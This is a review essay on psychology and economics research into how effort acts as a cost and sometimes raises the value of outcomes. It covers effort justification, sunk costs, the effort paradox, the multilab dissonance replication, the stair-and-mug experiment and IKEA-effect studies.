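# Effort as Both a Cost and a Source of Value in Human Choice

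## Reading value from cost, and four ways effort upsets the reading

Effort means intensifying mental or physical activity to achieve an outcome, for example by pedalling harder on a hill or concentrating harder on a tax form. Most people avoid it when they can, so psychologists and economists usually count it as a cost, and everyone else tends to take hard work as a sign of strong desire. Since the 1950s, though, psychologists have also collected cases in which effort seems to add value, as when people value a thing more because they worked for it or choose a task because it is hard. Anyone trying to infer what people want from what they do has to account for both the cost and the added value.

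The definition roughly follows Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018), in *The Effort Paradox*, and distinguishes effort from difficulty, time and money. Difficulty belongs to the task, while effort is what the person puts in, so someone who has given up on a very hard puzzle may put no effort into it. Someone can also spend three hours waiting for a bus without exerting any effort. Not every researcher uses the word this way. *The “Effort Elephant” in the Room* (Perspectives on Psychological Science) describes current definitions of mental effort as often imprecise and "sometimes diametrically opposed".

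### The inference from cost to value

Suppose someone can have a mug, priced at 15 Polish zloty (about four US dollars), on condition that she first climbs 270 stairs. Marcowski, Białaszek and Winkielman (2025), in *Effort Can Have Positive, Negative, and Nonmonotonic Impacts on Outcome Value*, put offers of this kind to people in Warsaw. She accepts and climbs. If each stair costs her *k* and she climbs *e* of them, an onlooker can conclude that the mug's value to her, *V*, satisfies

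*V* ≥ *k* × *e*.

With an invented *k* of 0.05 zloty per stair, the mug is worth at least 13.50 zloty to her. Economists call this kind of inference revealed preference, meaning that someone who accepts a cost to get a thing values it at least that much. The inference gives only a minimum, because the onlooker can't tell whether she would have climbed two thousand stairs.

The floor on the mug's value includes only the costs she knew about when she chose. If she expected 100 stairs, climbed them, and found another 170, going on made sense as long as the mug was worth at least 170 × *k*, so her climb doesn't show that it was worth 270 × *k*. The onlooker also needs to know *k*, which differs between a trained runner and a man with a bad knee. Finally, the formula depends on the climb being a cost to her and on the mug's value staying the same while she climbs.

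These assumptions mostly work well enough because of a regularity that the psychologist Clark Hull described in 1943 as the law of less work, also known as the law of least work. When two courses of action bring the same reward equally often, Hull wrote, an animal will "gradually learn to choose the less laborious" one. Rats in a maze, for example, come to favour the arm that takes less effort.

Hull had physical work in mind, and for decades psychologists assumed that thinking obeyed the same law without testing this directly. Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010) tested it in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*. Forty-three people each chose 500 times between two decks of cards on a screen. Each card showed a coloured digit, and the colour determined whether they had to judge the digit's size or judge whether it was even. The colour changed from one card to the next one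 time in ten in one deck and nine times in ten in the other, so the second deck required far more switching between judgements. Thirty-six of the 43 drew more often from the deck with fewer switches, though nobody had told them that the decks differed. They were not trying to leave sooner, since they believed the session would last an hour whatever they did. A wish to avoid mistakes doesn't explain the preference either, because 14 participants made proportionally more errors on the easier deck and 13 of those still preferred it.

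People will also pay to avoid mental work. Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau (2026), in *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?*, review experiments with a memory task in which participants watch a stream of letters and report whether each one matches the letter a fixed number of places back. Participants give up money, and will even choose physical pain, to avoid the hardest versions. Choices like these are roughly the closest anyone has come to measuring *k*.

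Whether people dislike effort itself is a separate dispute. In *Do people really avoid effort?*, André and colleagues (2026) argue that people avoid wasted effort and that effort is not inherently aversive. In Neuroscience News' *Humans Avoid Wasted Effort Rather Than Exertion*, André compares effort to money and points out that people prefer the easy route only when the rewards are equal. Hull's law covers only that case, so the two sides disagree less on this point than they seem to. The inference from cost to value holds either way, because it requires only that people don't exert effort for nothing, just as a price can be informative even if nobody finds paying unpleasant. André also reports a finding that is harder to square with the inference. Children of around six smile more after succeeding at a hard task than at an easy one, as if the difficulty had added something to the success.

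### Where the inference goes wrong

Effort justification means valuing an outcome more because one worked or suffered to get it. *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (Aronson and Mills, 1959) gives the example of people who travel a great distance to see a film, whom one would expect to be more impressed by it than people who saw it nearby. On the usual account, people feel uncomfortable about having gone to a lot of trouble for something mediocre, and they relieve the discomfort by thinking better of it afterwards.

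In the closely related IKEA effect, people value an object more because they made or assembled it themselves. Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2011) named it after the Swedish furniture company in *The IKEA effect*. They illustrate it with instant cake mixes, which American housewives resisted in the 1950s until manufacturers changed the recipe so that the cook had to add an egg. They acknowledge that the mixes probably caught on for several reasons, so the story doesn't prove the effect. By ordinary economic reasoning, a customer who does part of the manufacturer's job should want a discount for it. Here too, the value changes after the work is done. But making an object can bring benefits that climbing stairs for it does not, such as a fit to one's own taste, and a study of the effect has to exclude them.

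A sunk cost is something already spent that no later choice can recover. The sunk-cost effect is being more likely to continue with something, or to use it, because of what one has already spent on it. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) say the spending may be money, effort or time, and attribute the effect to a desire not to appear wasteful. For example, a reader who is bored 300 pages into a novel might read the last 200 so that the first 300 will not have been for nothing. She has become more willing to continue without liking the book any better, so an onlooker who judges her taste in novels by how many pages she reads will get it badly wrong.

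Some people enjoy effort itself. Some climbers choose a mountain because it is arduous, and commuters do Sudoku with nothing to win. Psychologists call the enjoyment of demanding thought "need for cognition" and measure it with a questionnaire. One theory, learned industriousness, holds that effort becomes rewarding in itself after it has been repeatedly paired with reward. To someone who enjoys effort, the mug may not matter. She values the climb itself, which she can look forward to and enjoy on the way up.

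### The effort paradox

These findings came from separate areas of psychology and economics, while the leading neuroscience models of effort continued to treat it purely as a cost. In 2018, Inzlicht and colleagues brought the findings together under the name "effort paradox", the idea that the same exertion people avoid can also make things worth more to them. Their review lists twelve theories and phenomena and classifies each by whether the product of the effort or the effort itself gains value, and by whether the gain comes before, during or after the exertion. In seven of the twelve, the product gains value after the exertion. That count overstates the evidence a little, because several of the seven are rival explanations of roughly the same finding. The seven also include the sunk-cost effect, though the example of the bored reader suggests that it doesn't always belong there.

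How effort affects an outcome's value depends a good deal on timing. Prospective valuation is how much the outcome is worth to someone before the effort, and retrospective valuation is how much it is worth afterward. In the stair experiment, when the mug and the exertion were real, Marcowski and colleagues found that people valued the mug less if they still had to climb the stairs and more if they had supposedly already climbed them.

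The 2018 review also puts the two kinds of gain into formulas, and a stripped-down version shows what each does to the onlooker's floor. Assume that the climber is sure to get the mug and that everything scales evenly with the number of stairs. On the ordinary view the whole undertaking is worth *V* − *ke* to her. If effort amplifies the outcome, it is worth

*V*(1 + *we*) − *ke*,

where *w* is the boost that each stair gives to the mug's value. If effort is rewarding in itself, it is worth

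*V* + *re* − *ke*,

where *r* is the pleasure in each stair.

If effort amplifies the mug's value and *w* is 0.001, climbing 270 stairs adds 27 per cent to that value. If she foresees the boost, she will climb for a mug worth only 10.63 zloty to her beforehand, so the onlooker's floor of 13.50 is too high. If she does not foresee it, the floor holds for her valuation at the bottom of the stairs, but at the top she will report a figure 27 per cent higher. Enjoying the climb can lower the floor further. The floor falls to 8.10 zloty when *r* is 0.02 zloty, and disappears once *r* reaches *k*, because she would then climb even without a mug. The amplified value depends on getting the mug (and Inzlicht and colleagues expect failure to feel worse after more work), whereas she enjoys the climb whether or not she gets it.

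Sunk-cost persistence works more like a penalty for stopping, and fits neither formula. If climbing the remaining stairs would bother her as much as losing 5 zloty, and giving up now as much as losing 4, she will carry on for a mug worth 1 zloty.

The chapter *Effort paradox redux* (Inzlicht, Campbell and Saunders, 2025) reviews the evidence on both sides again and adds three possible ways to resolve the paradox. It may be an illusion that arises when people feel good about an outcome and wrongly credit the feeling to the effort. There may be no paradox, because people who seek out effort are simply maximising reward, as the law of least work predicts. Or effort may be both costly and valued because this combination keeps people from exerting themselves too little or too much.

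Of these, the appeal to reward maximisation best preserves the inference from cost to value, but it makes the inference vaguer. We can still infer from the climb that the woman wanted something at least enough to make up for the effort. She might have wanted the mug, the exercise, or the satisfaction of reaching the top, and nobody can tell which from the climb alone. This is a problem of identifiability, meaning whether even an unlimited amount of the available kind of data could single out one explanation. The problem arises both for a human onlooker and for a computer doing inverse reinforcement learning, which means computing the goals or rewards that would best explain an agent's observed behaviour.

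### Raised or revealed

Suppose a survey finds that people who climbed 270 stairs for their mugs like them more than people who got the same mug without the climb. The climb may have made them value the mugs more, which is called effort justification. Or the people who already cared more about mugs may have been the ones willing to climb, in which case their effort reflected how much they valued the mugs without changing it. The same question about whether effort raised the value or reflected it arises for every finding about effort and value.

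Aronson and Mills illustrate the problem on their first page with an example about clubs. A club with a harsh initiation attracts only people who badly want to join, while a club without one also attracts people who are less interested. Imagine ten students whose interest in joining runs from 1 to 10. If the easy club attracts everyone at 3 or above, its members average 6.5. If the harsh club attracts only those at 8 or above, its members average 9. Members of the harsh club like it more, even though the initiation didn't change how any of them felt. This difference is due to selection, meaning that the people who accept a cost already valued the goal more. The same sorting can happen over time (attrition bias), as when less interested people leave a long queue and only the most interested remain.

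The two possibilities add up in a simple way. Compare people who paid a cost with people who didn't:

observed difference in liking = change that paying caused in the payers + difference in liking that would have existed anyway.

Observation alone measures only the left-hand side of the equation. Any split between the terms on the right that gives the same sum will fit the data, and a larger survey of the same kind only estimates that sum more precisely. Adjusting statistically for prior interest helps if researchers measured that interest well before people incurred the cost, which they seldom do.

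Random assignment deals with this directly. The experimenter flips a coin to decide who faces the heavy cost, so both groups want the goal about equally to begin with, and the last term is zero on average. Any remaining gap larger than chance would produce is due to the cost or to something that accompanied it, such as tiredness or extra time spent with the object. The experimenter still has to rule out these other causes one by one.

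The coin flip also has to determine who climbs the stairs, not just who is asked to. If a third of the people assigned to the stairs leave when they see them, those who reach the top are again the keener ones, and comparing them with everyone in the other group reintroduces selection. An experimenter can prevent this by giving people little room to refuse, but then climbing no longer shows that the mug was worth the effort to them, because they had no real choice.

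## Experiments that assign effort and then measure value

Members of a club with a harsh initiation might be keener even if the initiation didn't change them, so Aronson and Mills invented an initiation and randomly assigned women to it. Sixty-three college women agreed to join group discussions on the psychology of sex. Each came to the laboratory alone and heard that she would replace someone in a group that had been meeting for several weeks. Twenty-one women joined straight away. The other 42 first had to pass an "embarrassment test", and all of them did. They read aloud to the experimenter, who supposedly watched for blushing and hesitation. In the mild condition they read five words such as "virgin" and "petting". In the severe condition they read 12 obscene words and two vivid sex scenes from contemporary novels.

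Each woman then put on headphones, expecting to hear her new group, but everyone heard the same recording of three students mumbling and contradicting one another about the sexual behaviour of lower animals. Aronson and Mills had made it as dull as they could, so that anyone who had suffered to get in would have a disappointing group to explain away. Afterwards, each woman rated the discussion and its participants on 17 scales from 0 to 15.

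The severe group's ratings totaled 195.3 on average, against 171.1 for the mild group and 166.7 for the women who took no test. That is about 11.5 per scale in the severe group and about 10 in the other two. Only one woman refused the test, so selection is unlikely to have biased the comparison much. With 21 women in each group, though, the size of the gap is very uncertain. The published figures imply that the true difference between severe and mild could be anywhere from about 3 to about 45 points, so they are decent evidence that severity raised the ratings but don't give a good estimate of how much.

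Reading aloud also takes very little effort, so Aronson and Mills were assigning embarrassment rather than exertion. The experiment is still relevant because effort justification covers suffering as well as work, but its result applies to climbing stairs only if exertion and embarrassment affect value in the same way.

### Ruling out the rivals

Random assignment can't separate the unpleasantness of the test from other things that came with it. The obscene passages may have aroused the women or led them to expect livelier meetings later. Relief at getting through the test might have made almost anything that followed seem pleasant.

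Gerard and Mathewson (1966), in *The effects of severity of initiation on liking for a group*, addressed both possibilities by replacing the embarrassing reading with electric shocks. Their recording was a dull discussion of cheating in college. Some women took the shocks as a test for admission to the group, while others took them as part of an unrelated experiment and then heard the same discussion. Stronger shocks led to higher ratings only among women trying to get into the group. Shocks have no sexual content, so arousal and curiosity about sex don't explain the result. Relief doesn't explain it either, because it should have followed a strong shock whatever the shock was for. The same reasoning counts against simple contrast, in which the group seems better because the moment before was worse.

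Neither experiment rules out another explanation. A woman may assume that a group with a demanding entrance test must be worth joining, much as a shopper may assume that an expensive wine is good. She would then rate the group more highly even if she had no discomfort to relieve.

Few people have repeated this work. Kamau (2013), in *What does being initiated severely into a group do*, comes closest to a modern replication. She put 70 people through a severe or a mild initiation and gave about half of them a reward for completing it. The effect of severity depended on whether they got the reward, but each of the four groups had only about 17 or 18 people, too few to settle much. Nobody appears to have published a meta-analysis of effort justification or a preregistered direct replication, in which researchers commit to their analysis before collecting data. *A trans-paradigm theoretical synthesis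 of cognitive dissonance theory* (2011) covers five experimental methods from neighbouring research, but not effort justification.

Real initiations give less encouraging results. *Affiliation During Naturalistic Severe and Mild Initiations* (Lodewijkx and Syroit, 2001) compared newcomers to two Dutch student organisations. One sent about 200 women to a campsite for a week, where they dug ditches, slept little and stood through roll-calls of up to four hours. The women then attended evening gatherings at which they risked public humiliation. The other organisation ran a gentler camp for 47 men and women. The harsher initiation did not make newcomers like their group more, and across both organisations, those in the worst mood tended to like their group least.

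These students were not randomly assigned, and the organisations also differed in size, politics and the sexes they admitted. Still, selection should have raised liking for the harsh organisation, because its newcomers had signed up for something gruelling and ten women, presumably among the less committed, left the camp in the first week. If severity adds much to liking, it is a little surprising that the harsh organisation showed no advantage.

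### The 39-laboratory test

Aronson and Mills derived their prediction from cognitive dissonance, Leon Festinger's theory that people feel discomfort when two of their thoughts conflict and will change one of them to relieve it. The theory's predictions also cover many situations that involve no hardship, including the one used in its largest test.

In the induced-compliance method, researchers get people to argue for something they oppose and then check whether their opinions have moved towards the argument. On the standard account, opinions should move more when people feel they chose to write, since someone acting on instructions has an excuse. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries for *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. At most of the laboratories, the topic was a supposed plan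 to raise tuition fees. One group wrote arguments for the increase after the experimenter reminded them that they could decline. A second group was instructed to write such arguments. A third group, also free to decline, suggested other topics for the university to look into.

After exclusions, the main analysis included 3,822 students. On a nine-point scale of support for the policy, those given a choice averaged 2.60 and those told to write averaged 2.66, a difference of −0.03 standard deviations (95 per cent interval −0.10 to 0.04). The reminder did make students feel freer to refuse, with an average rating of 6.50 out of 9, compared with 4.44 for those told to write. The 1983 experiment that served as the model had ten people in each condition and found an effect of 2.40 standard deviations.

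Students who wrote against their own view did differ from those who wrote about other topics, who averaged 2.14, about a quarter of a standard deviation lower. The difference may come from dissonance that doesn't depend on choice, or from students persuading themselves by thinking up arguments.

Earlier researchers usually dropped participants who refused to write the essay or who argued for their own side. These people probably hold the strongest views and are the least likely to change them, so dropping them can make the randomly assigned groups less comparable. Vaidis and colleagues, working across 39 laboratories, kept them in the main analysis and found no effect of choice. A second analysis without them gave the same result.

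Defenders of the method made two main replies. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones argued that the students who wrote on instruction still felt moderately free, so both groups may have experienced dissonance. Pauer, Linne and Erb reanalysed the data and found that, among students who argued for the unpopular policy, those who felt freer ended up favouring it more. Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues discuss both replies in *Cognitive Dissonance*, as does the replication team.

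Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, answered that low-choice participants in nine earlier studies had felt even freer, yet those studies had counted as support for the theory. They also pointed out that the reanalysis rests on a correlation. Students who strongly oppose higher fees may feel less free while writing in favour of them and may also be harder to persuade, so the correlation needn't mean that feeling free changed anyone's mind. But the experiment had no group that felt it had almost no choice, so the objection about moderate freedom remains open.

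All this weakens dissonance theory more than it weakens the findings about effort. The 39 laboratories tested a condition that many dissonance researchers had treated as essential, and it made no difference. Nobody in the experiment worked or suffered to obtain anything, so the experiment doesn't directly test whether hardship raises value. If the women in Aronson and Mills's severe condition did like their group more, something other than dissonance could explain it. The experiment does weaken the findings about effort indirectly, because dissonance theory is now a weaker reason to believe a result from 63 women. The research on effort also shares the problem of small samples with earlier dissonance research. Sleegers and colleagues list about a hundred earlier induced-compliance experiments, and most had fewer than 25 people per condition, as Aronson and Mills did.

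### The mug and the stairs

Marcowski and colleagues measured value in money at five levels of effort, so their stair experiment can show the shape of the relationship between effort and value as well as its direction. Their 91 participants chose repeatedly between the mug and a sum of money that started at 7.50 zloty. The sum went up whenever a participant took the mug and down whenever they took the money, until the two were about equally attractive. Everyone did this for 45, 75, 115, 175 and 270 stairs, in random order.

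Some participants could get the mug by climbing the stairs. Others were told they had already earned it by climbing the stairs, and decided whether to keep it or give it up for money. In the first session, the stairs, the mug and the money were all imaginary. Two to three weeks later, some participants chose again with a real mug and real money, and received the outcome of one choice picked at random. The rest repeated the imaginary version.

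With the real mug, the slope of people's choices against effort (scaled so that 270 stairs equals 1) was −0.19 for stairs they had yet to climb and +0.10 for stairs they had supposedly already climbed. In the imaginary version, the slopes were −0.35 and −0.06, so merely imagining past effort didn't make the mug more attractive.

The evidence for the positive slope is weak. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.01 to 0.19, the estimate comes from only one of the experiment's four groups, and the study was not preregistered. The evidence for the contrast between looking ahead and looking back is stronger, with an estimate of 0.29 and an interval from 0.15 to 0.44.

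The positive slope also doesn't show that climbing another hundred stairs would have raised the mug's value. Everyone in the real condition had climbed 270 steps on a stepping machine before that session's choices, without knowing how the climb would figure in them. Those looking back were then told that the mug had taken 45 stairs to earn, or 175, depending on the round. Only the stated number varied, since they had all done the same climb. They may have inferred that things that take more work to get are better, or they may have followed what the question seemed to suggest.

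A smaller concern is that ownership could explain why participants chose the mug more often overall when it was supposedly already theirs (58 per cent) than when they still had to earn it (36 per cent). People often want more money to give up a thing than they would pay to get it. But the people looking back supposedly owned the mug at every effort level, so ownership alone doesn't explain why it became more attractive as the number of stairs rose.

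To describe individual differences, Marcowski and colleagues fitted this formula to each person's choices:

*sv*(*x*) = *x*[1 + ωδ₁*E*^γ₁ − (1 − ω)δ₂*E*^γ₂].

Here *x* is the mug's nominal value, 15 zloty, and *sv*(*x*) is its value to the person after accounting for effort. *E* is effort as a share of the maximum, so 135 stairs is 0.5. The term with δ₁ and γ₁ is the value effort adds, and the term with δ₂ and γ₂ is the value it takes away. Each δ sets the strength of the effect, and each γ sets its curvature. When γ is above 1, the effect grows slowly at first and then faster as effort increases. The weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets the relative influence of the gain and the loss.

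In one of their examples, δ₁ is 4, γ₁ is 1.5, δ₂ and γ₂ are both 3, and ω is 0.5. The formula then reduces to *x*(1 + 2*E*^1.5 − 1.5*E*³). The mug is worth 1.52 times its nominal value at *E* = 0.5, 1.66 times at 0.8 and 1.50 times at 1. The gain grows faster than the loss until around 206 stairs, where value peaks. Someone with these parameters would value the mug at 22.50 zloty whether it took 130 stairs or 270, so an onlooker who assumed that more stairs always meant a higher cost would misread her.

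When the stairs lay ahead, 41 per cent of people had curves that only fell, 8 per cent had curves that only rose, and 51 per cent had curves that changed direction. When the stairs were supposedly behind them, the shares were 25, 16 and 59 per cent. These shares include the imaginary choices. Even when people were looking back, more of them had curves that only fell than curves that only rose, which the average slope with the real mug does not show.

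The formula predicted 71 to 73 per cent of choices held back from the fitting, compared with about 67 per cent for the best competing formulas. The meaning of its parameters is less clear. Because ω was higher when people looked back, Marcowski and colleagues concluded that the positive side of effort had gained influence. But ω enters the formula only through the products ωδ₁ and (1 − ω)δ₂. In the example, raising ω from 0.5 to 0.8 gives exactly the same curve if δ₁ changes to 2.5 and δ₂ to 7.5. So choices alone can identify the curve but not ω, however many choices there are.

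In the formula, the zloty cost of climbing the stairs also rises with the value of the prize, whereas in the simple *k* × *e* it is the same for any prize. The experiment can't show which is right because it used only one mug at one nominal value.

### Brain responses to rewards after effort

Other researchers test whether effort changes the brain's response to a reward. They usually measure the reward positivity, an electrical signal at the scalp that is larger after good news than after bad and appears within about a third of a second. That leaves people little time to adjust their responses, but a larger signal doesn't necessarily mean that someone would pay more for the reward.

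Marcowski and colleagues cite *Cognitive Effort Exertion Enhances Electrophysiological Responses to Rewarding Outcomes* (Bogdanov, Renault and colleagues, 2022) as evidence that mental effort raises the value of what follows. The study found stronger brain responses after demanding trials, but to losses as well as gains. This could mean that people care more about an outcome once they have worked for it, or that hard work left them more alert.

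Harmon-Jones, Clarke and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of perceived effort on reward valuation*, found that among people doing a high-effort task, those who felt they were working harder had a larger reward positivity. Selection could explain this result, because people who wanted the reward more may have tried harder for it.

Assigning a hard task doesn't guarantee that people try equally hard in every condition. In *Dissociable after-effects of prosocial acts*, effort raised the reward positivity when people worked for themselves and lowered it when they worked for someone else. A reviewer objected that participants may not have tried as hard when working for others, since they took longer over those tasks and reported less effort.

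*Does effort increase or decrease reward valuation* (Harmon-Jones and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to reconcile the conflicting results. As predicted, high effort increased the response to reward when people felt in control and decreased it when they did not. This fits poorly with the 39-laboratory study, in which a sense of choice made no difference, although the two studies measured quite different things.

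Requiring people to do the hard task prevents selection, but it also takes away the control that the gain in value may depend on. Aronson and Mills largely avoided this problem because they told each woman that she didn't have to take the embarrassment test, and all but one still took it.

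## Experiments with things people make themselves

Effort is hard to isolate in studies of the IKEA effect, because people who assemble furniture may also adapt it to their taste, become familiar with it, or see it as proof that they can follow instructions. Norton and colleagues limited these benefits by using plain, standard products and randomly choosing who would build them.

In their first experiment, 52 students received either the parts of a black IKEA storage box with instructions or the same box already assembled, which they could inspect. All of them then bid for the box in front of them. Builders bid 78 cents on average and inspectors bid 48 cents. Based on the published figures, the true gap could be anywhere from about 2 to 58 cents. Builders also liked the box more, rating it 3.81 out of 7, compared with 2.50 for inspectors.

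Participants bid real money, and the rules gave them a reason to bid honestly. The experimenters drew a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the box at the drawn price. Suppose the box is worth 80 cents to a student. If she bids 50 and the price is 60, she misses a box she would gladly have bought. If she bids a dollar and the price is 90, she overpays. Her bid determines whether she buys but not what she pays, so she does best to bid exactly 80. If she were rating the box on a scale instead, she could praise her own work without risking any money.

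The second experiment used the same method with 106 people and origami. Those who had folded a paper crane or frog bid 23 cents for it on average. People who had folded nothing bid 5 cents for the same creations and 27 cents for ones that experienced folders had made. When 14 more students folded cranes, they bid 19 cents on average and guessed that the average student would bid 21. They seem to have misjudged what their cranes were worth to other people, rather than knowing that their work was poor and simply not wanting to lose it.

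In the third experiment, 118 students worked in pairs, and the two students in each pair had different Lego sets of 10 to 12 pieces. Some got their sets ready-made, some built them, and some built them and then took them apart. Each student bid for their own set and their partner's.

| What the students did | Average bid for own set | Average bid for partner's set |
|---|---|---|
| Received it ready-made | $0.32 | $0.26 |
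| Built it | $0.84 | $0.42 |
| Built it and took it apart | $0.43 | $0.29 |

In the Lego experiment, the higher bidder won and paid her own bid. To get a bargain, a student had to bid less than the set was worth to her, and how much less depended on what she expected her partner to bid. The Lego bids are therefore a less direct measure of value than the bids for boxes. Builders offered more for their partner's set than students with ready-made sets did, perhaps because they expected the partner to bid high for her own work. Building may also have made them keener on Lego in general.

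Taking the set apart cut the gap between the two bids from 42 cents to 14, a gap too small to distinguish from chance in this sample. In a last experiment, some of the 39 participants finished a storage box and others had to stop before the final two steps. Finishers bid $1.46 on average and the others 59 cents. Norton and colleagues concluded that labour adds value only when it succeeds.

The Lego experiment is better evidence for this than the unfinished box. A pile of pieces is less attractive to buy than a finished model, but the comparison is fair because the partner's set was in pieces too. An unfinished box is also worth less to anyone, and nobody bid on a box that someone else had left unfinished. Still, 87 cents is a large reduction for a box that would have taken little work to complete.

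### Taste, handling and attention

Builders followed fixed instructions for the boxes and the Lego, so they couldn't adapt them to their taste. They did spend longer touching what they built, which can make people value an object more. But the students who took their Lego apart had handled it longest, and they bid about half as much as those who left it assembled.

*When and how does labour lead to love?* (Marsh, Kanngiesser and Hood, 2018) tested the effects of handling and attention more directly, with children at a science museum. Each child rated a foam monster on a five-face scale from very unhappy to very happy, then built an identical monster by sticking on its eyes and other parts, and rated both. In a separate round, the child used a ready-made monster as a counter in a board game.

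The 32 children aged five to six raised their rating of the monster they had built by 0.82 points and their rating of its twin by 0.36. After the board game, they raised their rating of the monster they had held by 0.28 and that of its twin by 0.21, so handling made little difference. The 32 children aged three to four showed no reliable preference for the monster they had built (0.63 against 0.50).

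The older children might have looked more closely at a monster while building it than while moving it round a board, so Marsh and colleagues had another 32 five- and six-year-olds complete a drawing of a monster, which also required close attention. The monster they drew gained no more than its twin (0.34 against 0.41), while one they built gained far more (0.94 against 0.13).

### Competence

Mochon, Norton and Ariely (2012), in *Bolstering and Restoring Feelings of Competence via the IKEA Effect*, proposed that people value what they build because it shows them and others that they are competent. In their first experiment, people who built a Lego car bid $1.20 for it, compared with 57 cents from people who only examined one. Builders were also prouder of the car and more eager to show it off. When the analysis controlled for these feelings, the effect of building on bids fell by about half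 and was no longer statistically significant. Good mood did not explain the effect in the same way.

But people reported their pride after bidding, and the experiment didn't vary it. Someone who likes the car for another reason may well feel prouder of it, so pride could be a result of the higher valuation rather than its cause.

The second experiment avoided this problem by changing how much people needed to feel competent. Students ranked 11 personal values and wrote about either their top-ranked or their ninth-ranked value. In theory, people who have just affirmed a central value have less need to prove themselves through a storage box they built. Among students who wrote about their ninth-ranked value, builders bid 72 cents and non-builders bid 46. Among those who wrote about their top value, builders bid 49 cents and non-builders bid 58, but this difference was not reliable.

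This is better evidence than the pride ratings because the essay topics were randomly assigned. However, the result is barely statistically significant, and writing about a cherished value may change more than the need to feel competent.

Mochon and colleagues also shook some people's confidence with very difficult maths problems, gave others easy problems, and then asked both groups whether they would rather assemble a bookcase themselves or have it arrive assembled. Of those given difficult problems, 58 per cent preferred to assemble it themselves, compared with 33 per cent of those given easy ones. Nobody bought or built a bookcase, so this shows at most that lowering people's confidence makes building more appealing.

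### Ownership

People may feel that something they built is their own, which could raise its value to them, just as owning the mug might have done in the stair experiment. Sarstedt, Neubert and Barth (2017), in *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication*, again found that people would pay more for what they had assembled, and concluded that a feeling of ownership underlies the effect. Marsh, Gil and Kanngiesser (2022), in *The Influence of Collaboration and Culture on the IKEA Effect*, point out that the evidence for this conclusion is a correlation between how strongly makers felt they owned their creations and how highly they valued them. The feeling also accounted for only part of the effect.

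Walasek, Rakow and Matthews, in *When does construction enhance product value?*, went further by assigning ownership as well as assembly. In their first experiment, 168 people each either built a toy science kit, built a different kit, watched a video of someone building the first kit, or did something unrelated. They then learned whether the first kit belonged to them. The median valuation among owners who had built it was at least 56 per cent higher than in any other group. Building made no detectable difference among non-owners.

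The pattern was the same in an experiment with wooden butterflies. In a Lego experiment, owners who had built their set also asked the most for it, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

These results conflict with those of Norton and colleagues, whose builders bid for boxes they did not own. Perhaps those builders felt that the boxes were theirs, whereas Walasek and colleagues told people that the kits were not theirs. Someone who learns that she has been working on another person's property may regard her labour as wasted and expect a discount. Walasek and colleagues also had only about 21 people in each group of their first experiment, so they could easily have missed a modest rise among non-owners.

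Marsh, Kanngiesser and Hood had 64 five- and six-year-olds build monsters. Before and after building, the children divided ten toy gold coins between a monster and another object to show how much each was worth. They knew that they could not keep their own monster, which would stay on the museum wall, but its value still rose by 0.92 coins, while the value of an identical monster hardly changed (−0.06).

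In a companion study of 128 children, half took home the monster they had built, and half had to leave theirs on the wall and received a different one to take home as a reward. Across both groups, the monster the child had built gained 1.09 coins and its twin lost 0.03. Children who kept their monster did not favour it reliably more than those who had to leave theirs.

Legal ownership therefore isn't necessary for the effect, at least in children. It may still contribute to it, because children in the companion study favoured their own monster whether they had built it or received it as a reward. Marsh and colleagues acknowledge that a child can feel a monster is hers even when she can't take it home. The wall also gave the children a chance to show off their work, which could have made up for losing it. The researchers suggest that a creation becomes part of the child's sense of self, which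 develops around the age when the effect appears, but they did not test this.

### The average effect

The doctoral dissertation *When labor leads to persuasion* (Pelled, 2023) combined 55 studies from 31 reports, with 5,454 participants. Making or designing a product raised its valuation by an average of 0.57 standard deviations across 45 studies (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 0.69). It raised liking of the product by the same amount across 17 studies (0.38 to 0.75).

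In 26 of the 45 valuation studies in the average, people could customise the product, for instance by designing their own T-shirt. The effect averaged 0.58 standard deviations in these studies and 0.56 in the others, which suggests that fit to taste is not a main cause. Among physical products, the effect was smaller with customisation (0.44) than without it (0.75). Pelled suggests that people who are free to design a product may notice that their design isn't very good. There was no detectable difference between products that were mainly useful and those that were mainly for pleasure.

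Making a product raised its value more in studies where people felt more ownership of it. Felt ownership explained 44 per cent of the variation in this effect across the 13 studies that measured it. Pelled considers whether effort matters mainly because it triggers a sense of ownership. Comparing 13 studies that differ in many other ways can't establish this, and only four studies measured competence or related feelings about oneself, too few to compare the two explanations fairly.

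The true average is probably smaller than 0.57. Pelled's checks suggest that studies with weak results are missing, and a correction involving 13 studies lowers the average to 0.38 (0.25 to 0.51). The meta-analysis does not seem to have appeared in a journal. No one seems to have published a large replication with adults between 2024 and 2026 either, so the IKEA effect has had no test comparable to the 39-laboratory test of dissonance.

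### Whether more work adds more value

If effort amplifies value as in the formula *V*(1 + *we*), sticking ten pieces on a monster should add twice as much value as sticking on five. Marsh, Kanngiesser and Hood tested for such a difference in both their coin studies by giving half the children a monster that was already half finished.

In the study where children took a monster home, the average value of the two monsters rose by 0.30 coins among children who attached ten pieces and by 0.76 among those who attached five. In the study with the wall, the increases were 0.27 and 0.59 coins. In both studies, the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance, and the extra work did not reliably strengthen children's preference for their own monster over its twin.

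Ten foam pieces are not much work, however. In the earlier experiments, children built a whole monster in about a minute and a half. They probably also had fun doing it, as Marsh and colleagues note, so five more pieces may not have felt like more effort.

The study of British and Indian children is relevant to the same point, although Marsh and colleagues designed it to test shared ownership. They paired 128 five- and six-year-olds in Bristol and Pune. In some pairs the children built one monster together, with half the pieces each, and in others each child built one alone. Overall, the monster that children had built rose in value by 1.06 coins, while an identical one fell by 0.27. Children who shared the work favoured their monster about as much as children who did all of it, and the results did not differ reliably between the two countries.

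For adults, the evidence on how the amount of effort affects value is mostly indirect. In seven of the studies that Pelled combined, a 3D printer made the product and participants did little more than press a button. The average effect was 0.34 standard deviations in those studies and 0.61 in the rest. The difference is consistent with more effort adding more value, but with so few printing studies it could be due to chance.

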